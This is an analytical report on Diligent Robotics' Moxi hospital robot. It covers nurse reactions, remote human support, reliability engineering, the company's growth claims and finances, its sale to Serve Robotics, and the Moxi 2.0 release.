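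Reactions were worse at MultiCare, a health system in Washington State that began using Moxi in 2023 and eventually had 14 robots. Nurses called them annoying and said they got in the way, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, an article on Nurse.org. By 2025 MultiCare had ended the program, and its managers gave financial reasons. Nodell (2026) wrote a mock obituary, *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, for the Washington State Nurses Association's newsletter, noting that the robot had lasted less than two years.

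The complaints were mainly about usefulness. One nurse told Seattle Met (2023) that Moxi was too slow, got stuck in doorways and often needed a human handler, and called it "kind of a Band-Aid" for problems with pay and working conditions. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at a hospital in Puyallup, said in Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that the robot got lost, called for help at elevator buttons and went back and forth in front of the doors. Head movements can't make a robot's behavior predictable if its software keeps changing its course.

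These are a few nurses' accounts, and the nurses' association has its own interest in staffing. But MultiCare's robots had the same friendly face, with eyes that turned into hearts, and that was not enough for them to succeed. MultiCare's experience contradicts Thomaz's report of easy acceptance but supports her view that a robot has to be useful as well as likable.

Other customers have wanted more robots. Children's Hospital Los Angeles went from two robots to three, and its innovation chief said in the Moxi 2.0 announcement that use had grown by more than 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Paying for a robot year after year is better evidence of acceptance than a warm welcome in the first week, although managers decide on the lease and nurses may have little say.

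### Who is in control

In 2018 Thomaz told Ackerman that Moxi was "fully autonomous". It drives itself, but it also depends on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere watches or steers a robot that cannot continue alone. A Diligent Robotics job advertisement, *Technical Support Specialist*, describes staff in Austin who monitor the fleet around the clock and provide "live support and in the moment troubleshooting". "Live support" could mean restarting a program, or looking through the robot's cameras and driving it down a corridor.

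Diligent Robotics also runs a telephone line for hospitals from an office that its *Customer Support Specialist* (2025) job posting calls the Robot Operations Center. Another posting for the same job lists duties such as phoning a pharmacy or laboratory when a delivery is late and arranging for someone to help the robot in person. The company's *Lead Clinical Robot Associate* posting is for a supervisor in Durham, North Carolina, whose work includes "monitoring and safely assisting" robots inside a hospital.

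According to The Robot Report, Diligent runs all of Moxi's safety functions on the robot itself, so they continue to work if the Wi-Fi fails. Moxi therefore probably doesn't rely on the people in Austin to avoid hitting anyone. The company promises that Moxi 2.0 will resolve more situations on its own, which implies that the older robots needed help with some of them.

Pharmacy and laboratory staff who get calls from the center know that somebody is watching the fleet. It is unclear whether hospitals tell patients, and a patient who sees a robot with a face has little reason to think of an office in another city. In the home-care project that Barbara Cherry described to Tietze and McBride, patients were more likely to be suspicious of a stranger caring for them than of a robot. Their trust in the robot might change if they learned that a stranger could be watching through its cameras.

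Recording raises a separate privacy question because Diligent sends data from its robots to cloud computers to train the software that guides the fleet. The Robot Report does not mention whether the data includes images of patients or how long the company keeps it. In Tallinn, staff could watch live video from the robot's night patrols, but the researchers recorded none of it and told participants so. Diligent could address the Texas patients' suspicion with a notice on the robot explaining what its cameras record and who can watch.

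## What robots can do now, and what it takes to make them dependable

At almost every hospital that adopts Moxi, somebody asks about a robot from a Hollywood film. Thomaz told Roberts that her team has to answer "No, that's the movies" and then explain exactly what Moxi does. To help people understand this, Diligent gives many demonstrations and limits the robot's speech.

Demonstrations can also mislead. In September 2018 Diligent released a video of the first Moxi picking items out of bins, and Ackerman warned that such videos "invariably show the best case scenarios". He wrote that if the prototype had worked perfectly, it would already have been a commercial product.

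### From feature complete to production ready

Thomaz said in 2022 that her biggest lesson from Diligent was how much work remains once a feature works. She used two terms from Starr Corbin, then the company's vice president of engineering. A feature is "feature complete" when the research team has shown that it works and is a good solution, and "production ready" when it works dependably for customers every day. Thomaz said that getting from the first stage to the second takes an entire team and largely determines how fast the company can release anything.

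Making a robot dependable takes so long because small failure rates add up over the steps of a task. Suppose a delivery has ten steps, such as opening a door or calling an elevator, and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Every step would look fine in a demonstration, but the robot would finish only about 90 percent of its deliveries without a failure. To reach 99 percent, engineers would have to cut the failure rate of every step to about one in a thousand.

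Some problems had little to do with robotics. Moxi regularly connects to cloud services, and Thomaz told Roberts that the team "had no clue how terrible hospital WiFi was going to be". The engineers spent a long time on a backup mobile connection that wouldn't run up a large data bill. Connectivity still needed attention four years later, when Diligent Robotics (2026) announced that the newest Moxi can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi and that T-Mobile is helping the company plan private 5G networks for hospitals.

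The early robot's open bins also worked, but Diligent had to replace them with locked storage to comply with hospitals' rules. Laboratory testing would not have exposed that problem.

Parts also wear out. In 2021, Thomaz told Heater that after more than a year in the field, the company could see which components needed to be more reliable. She called this the "fun longtail of robotics", meaning the many uncommon faults that engineers have to fix one by one.

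Suppliers can also disappear. Moxi's wheeled base came from Fetch Robotics, which Zebra Technologies bought in 2021. Zebra decided in 2025 to wind down its mobile robot business, and The Robot Report described Fetch's customers as in limbo. According to Serve Robotics' *Form 8-K/A* (2026), a filing that contains Diligent's audited accounts, Diligent agreed in January 2026 to pay Zebra about $5 million for leftover inventory, a software license and temporary hosting.

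According to the same accounts, Diligent earned $9.0 million in revenue in 2025 and spent $10.4 million directly on serving its customers, including depreciation on the robots, network and software costs, and the wages of people who support the robots on site or from the remote operating center. Depreciation on everything the company owned was only $2.5 million, so at least three-quarters of the cost of the service was for wages, software and network costs. This is good evidence for Thomaz's claim that a dependable robot needs a whole team behind it. The accounts don't show how much of the labor went into rescuing stuck robots, which would be even more useful to know.

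### From picking supplies to carrying them

Diligent started with a more ambitious robot than the one it now sells. In January 2018 Thomaz told Ackerman that robots that could both move around and handle objects would be most valuable to customers, because they could take on a much wider range of problems. That autumn she expected Moxi to do best at setting out supplies for care that staff could predict several hours ahead, such as care for a patient arriving from surgery.

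Moxi was still picking supplies in early 2020, and Thomaz explained to IEEE Spectrum how it worked. She called it "very structured manipulation", as opposed to general-purpose manipulation:

1. Diligent taught Moxi the layout of one particular supply room.
2. The robot used visual cues to work out where it was standing, and so where each bin was.
3. It used a grasp that it had learned for that category of object.
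4. It compared its sensor readings with those of a successful grasp, and tried again if they didn't match.

This was feasible because the bins seldom moved and the items were known in advance. The bins varied mainly in how full they were. But Moxi also needed somewhere to leave the supplies. About half the trial hospitals had a drawer outside each patient's room, and in some of the others Diligent installed something like a mailbox on the wall. The navigation software couldn't position the robot to the millimeter, so the engineers had to use cameras to line up the arm.

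By 2022 Diligent's main aim was point-to-point delivery, because Thomaz had concluded from the Texas trials that long trips took up the most nursing time. Someone at the pharmacy can load a container in a few seconds, but walking there and back takes many minutes. A robot that makes the trip therefore provides most of the benefit, even if it never picks anything up.

The arm still matters for getting around. *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics* (Wessling, 2026) presents it mainly as the part that opens doors and works elevators. An elevator button has the same shape and location every day, so pressing it is about as structured as a manipulation task can be.

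Thomaz says Diligent dropped picking based on what customers valued. The difficulty of picking probably contributed too, since Diligent would have had to teach the robot every new supply room. She has not published a success rate for picking, so it's hard to say how much each reason mattered. Either way, dropping it was sensible. The Robot Report praised Diligent for building a service robot that hospitals could use immediately "rather than try to perfect a humanoid general-purpose robot".

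Her realism seems to have grown with experience, though. In 2018 she described the prototype as already quite successful at a wide range of tasks. In 2022 she stressed how much work remains after a feature has been shown to work.

### When general-purpose robots might arrive

Roboticists and executives disagree widely about how soon a robot will be able to do most of what a person can do with their hands. Scientific American quotes two of the best-known forecasts. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem". Rodney Brooks, a former MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

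The optimistic case relies on simulation and data. A simulated robot can make millions of attempts at a task without breaking anything, and developers can copy what one robot learns to all the others. Nvidia sells computers and provides simulation software for this purpose, so Huang has a commercial interest in the forecast. Diligent uses both the computers and the software.

Loizos (2025) reports in *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst* that Brooks is especially skeptical of companies that try to teach robots dexterity with videos of people doing tasks. He thinks this training leaves out the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 specialized touch receptors, and a video shows where the fingers go but not what they feel or how hard they press.

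He has two further reasons for doubt, safety and cost. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot because it may fall. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that move real loads might become four times cheaper at best, a far smaller drop than the fall in the price of computing. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks was still calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

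Thomaz has not given a date of her own in her main interviews, but in 2020 she told IEEE Spectrum that it would be "awhile" before a robot could match a person at manipulation. That is closer to Brooks's view.

Her distinction between feature complete and production ready helps explain why the two forecasts are so far apart. Huang was talking about solving a technical problem, and Brooks about making a profit. Both could be right if a humanoid can do useful work in a few years but needs several more to do it reliably and cheaply. Diligent's experience suggests that this second stage can be long. The company had a prototype in hospitals in 2018 and was still losing money in 2025 on a robot that needs very little dexterity. Better AI might shorten the software work, but it would help less with spare parts or hospital rules.

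Newer evidence doesn't settle the question. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning in simulators or from people who operate them remotely. Sponsored content in The Robot Report in late 2026 describes a 24-hour trial in which six AgiBot G2 robots completed 1,730 tasks at a Shanghai convenience store. That is an encouraging rate of about one task every five minutes for each robot. But the count doesn't include failed attempts or help from people, and a one-day trial can't show that the robots would pay for themselves.

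### Whether Moxi is a humanoid

Thomaz told Roberts that Diligent avoided making Moxi look very human because people would then expect it to have human abilities. In October 2025, however, Diligent Robotics (2025) called Moxi an "MVP humanoid platform". MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that customers can use.

Thomaz's own remarks in that announcement do not include the word "humanoid", and companies have no agreed definition of it. Moxi has a head and a torso, but only one arm, and it has wheels. An undated company profile on Austin Startups uses the more cautious term "semi-humanoid". Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years' time, but in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he predicts that they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people. Moxi may be an early example of how broadly the word can be applied.

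Still, the label encourages the expectations that Thomaz had tried to avoid. It was also convenient in 2025, when investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoids and Diligent badly needed money. The company did not use the label when it began delivering the new robot in August 2026.

### How fast the fleet has grown

Thomaz has been less cautious about her company's growth than about its technology. In October 2021 she told Heater that Diligent was doubling the number of robots in use every quarter, but declined to give the number. The profile on Austin Startups, probably from late 2023 or 2024, mentions plans to grow two- to threefold in 2024 and 2025.

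| Date | Robots | Hospitals | Growth reported or expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Doubling every quarter | Heater |
| About 2024 | "100" or "close to 100" | Over 30 | Two- to threefold in 2024 and 2025 | Austin Startups |
| October 2025 | Not disclosed | Over 25 | Hospitals doubling every year; thousands of robots by 2030 | Diligent Robotics |
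| January 2026 | About 100 | Over 25 | None given | Wessling |
| August 2026 | Not disclosed | Over 25 | None given | Diligent Robotics |

Diligent's fleet can't have kept doubling every quarter for long. Even if it had only one robot in October 2021, it would have had 128 by July 2023. Thomaz was describing the rate at the time, not making a forecast, and a small fleet can double easily. But readers needed to know the fleet's size to judge what the rate meant.

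The later plans failed more clearly. The fleet was about the same size in January 2026 as in the profile, and the number of hospitals may have fallen. Diligent spent only $172,000 on property and equipment in 2025. Its robots had cost it $15.2 million, or roughly $150,000 each if there were 100, so $172,000 would buy about one more, though the company could have assembled a few others from parts it already had. "Growth" in the profile could refer to revenue instead of robots, but the accounts offer little support for that either. Payments that customers had made or owed for future service fell by 38 percent during the year.

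In May 2025, Diligent's lender agreed to advance a further $5 million if, among other conditions, Diligent's annual revenue reached $20 million by March 2026. Diligent's revenue for 2025 was less than $10 million.

Progress toward the October 2025 forecast has been slow. Doubling would have meant more than 50 hospitals by October 2026, but in August 2026 Diligent still reported "over 25". Serve Robotics, which now owns Diligent, had total revenue of $2.83 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (Sanders, 2026). Diligent alone averaged about $2.3 million a quarter in 2025, so even if all of Serve's revenue had come from hospitals, Diligent's revenue would have risen by only about 25 percent. To have 2,000 robots by the end of 2030, Diligent would need to expand its fleet by about 80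 percent every year from 2026 on.

### The sale to Serve Robotics

Serve, which runs sidewalk delivery robots, announced in January 2026 that it would buy Diligent for $29 million. Diligent had raised over $100 million, according to Robotics 24/7's *Serve Robotics acquires Diligent Robotics, expands physical AI platform beyond the sidewalk* (2026).

Diligent's shareholders received far less than $29 million. The price included up to $5.3 million that Serve would pay only if Diligent met certain milestones. Serve also paid about $19 million in cash to cover Diligent's debts and reduced the shareholders' portion by the same amount. After that and other adjustments, it issued them 32,835 shares when the deal closed, according to Serve Robotics' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Those shares were worth about $470,000 at the price the two companies had agreed to use, and holders of common stock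 received nothing.

Employees who stayed did better. Serve, which evidently wanted to keep the team, took over restricted stock units covering 1.3 million shares, which would be worth about $19 million at the same price. This form of pay normally depends on remaining with the company.

Diligent had little power to hold out for a better offer. It lost $22.7 million in 2025 and ended the year with $1.05 million in cash, enough for about 19 days at that year's rate of spending. It was also in default on a $10 million loan. In December it had borrowed $1.1 million on terms that required it to repay double if another company bought it.

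The sale therefore shows that Diligent had not built a business that could support itself. Hospitals were paying less than it cost to serve them, even before research, sales and administration. The sale does not show that Moxi was a bad robot, since hospitals kept using it and a company about to run out of money will sell cheaply whatever the quality of its product. Serve is betting that a larger fleet will bring down the cost of each delivery, which it might, since staff at one remote center can watch many robots. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Wessling that Serve had expanded its fleet from 100 robots to 2,000 in a year, and that he hoped to help Diligent do the same.

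Kashani's reasons for buying Diligent are close to Thomaz's views. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, he contrasts talk about what AI might make possible someday with robots that already work among people. He also told Wessling that he had always imagined humanoids as the future, but wanted to get there through products that make money. Diligent was not yet making money when he bought it.

### Moxi 2.0

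Diligent announced Moxi 2.0 in October 2025 and began delivering it in August 2026. The first customers include Children's Hospital Los Angeles, Edward Hospital near Chicago and Providence Saint John's Health Center in California.

The main new feature is what Diligent calls a World Model. In robotics, a world model is software that learns to predict how a robot's surroundings will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. If an orderly is pushing a bed down a corridor, for example, the model could estimate where the bed will be in a few seconds, so the robot can move aside early. Diligent says its model will improve navigation, help Moxi complete tasks and let it recover from unusual situations. The company keeps training the model on data from its fleet and sends the robots the improved software.

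Diligent's plans in October 2025 went further. It was developing what it called a foundation model, which would control the robot's actions directly and handle "high precision, complex manipulation" as well as crowded corridors. The August announcement covers navigation in much more detail than handling objects. Diligent may still be working on manipulation, but for now the new robot has the same main job as the old one.

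Most of the figures Diligent has published describe the hardware. Moxi 2.0 has faster perception and ten times the computing power of the first version. It can run for up to nine hours at a time and 18 hours a day, and it charges 30 percent faster. None of these figures measures how well the World Model works, and faster processing doesn't by itself mean faster or more reliable deliveries.

Longer running time may not matter much yet either. Diligent's total deliveries rose from one million in February 2025 to 1.25 million that October, or about ten a day for each of 100 robots. At 20 to 26 minutes per task, the average robot was busy for around four hours a day. Some robots may have been out of service, but most hospitals would probably benefit more from finding extra work for Moxi than from a bigger battery.

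Children's Hospital Los Angeles reported in the August announcement that its robots had completed more than 40,000 deliveries. That total includes deliveries going back to the first robots it leased, so it is evidence about the old version. To show that Moxi 2.0 is more dependable, Diligent would have to run both versions in the same hospital and publish how many deliveries each finished on time without human help.
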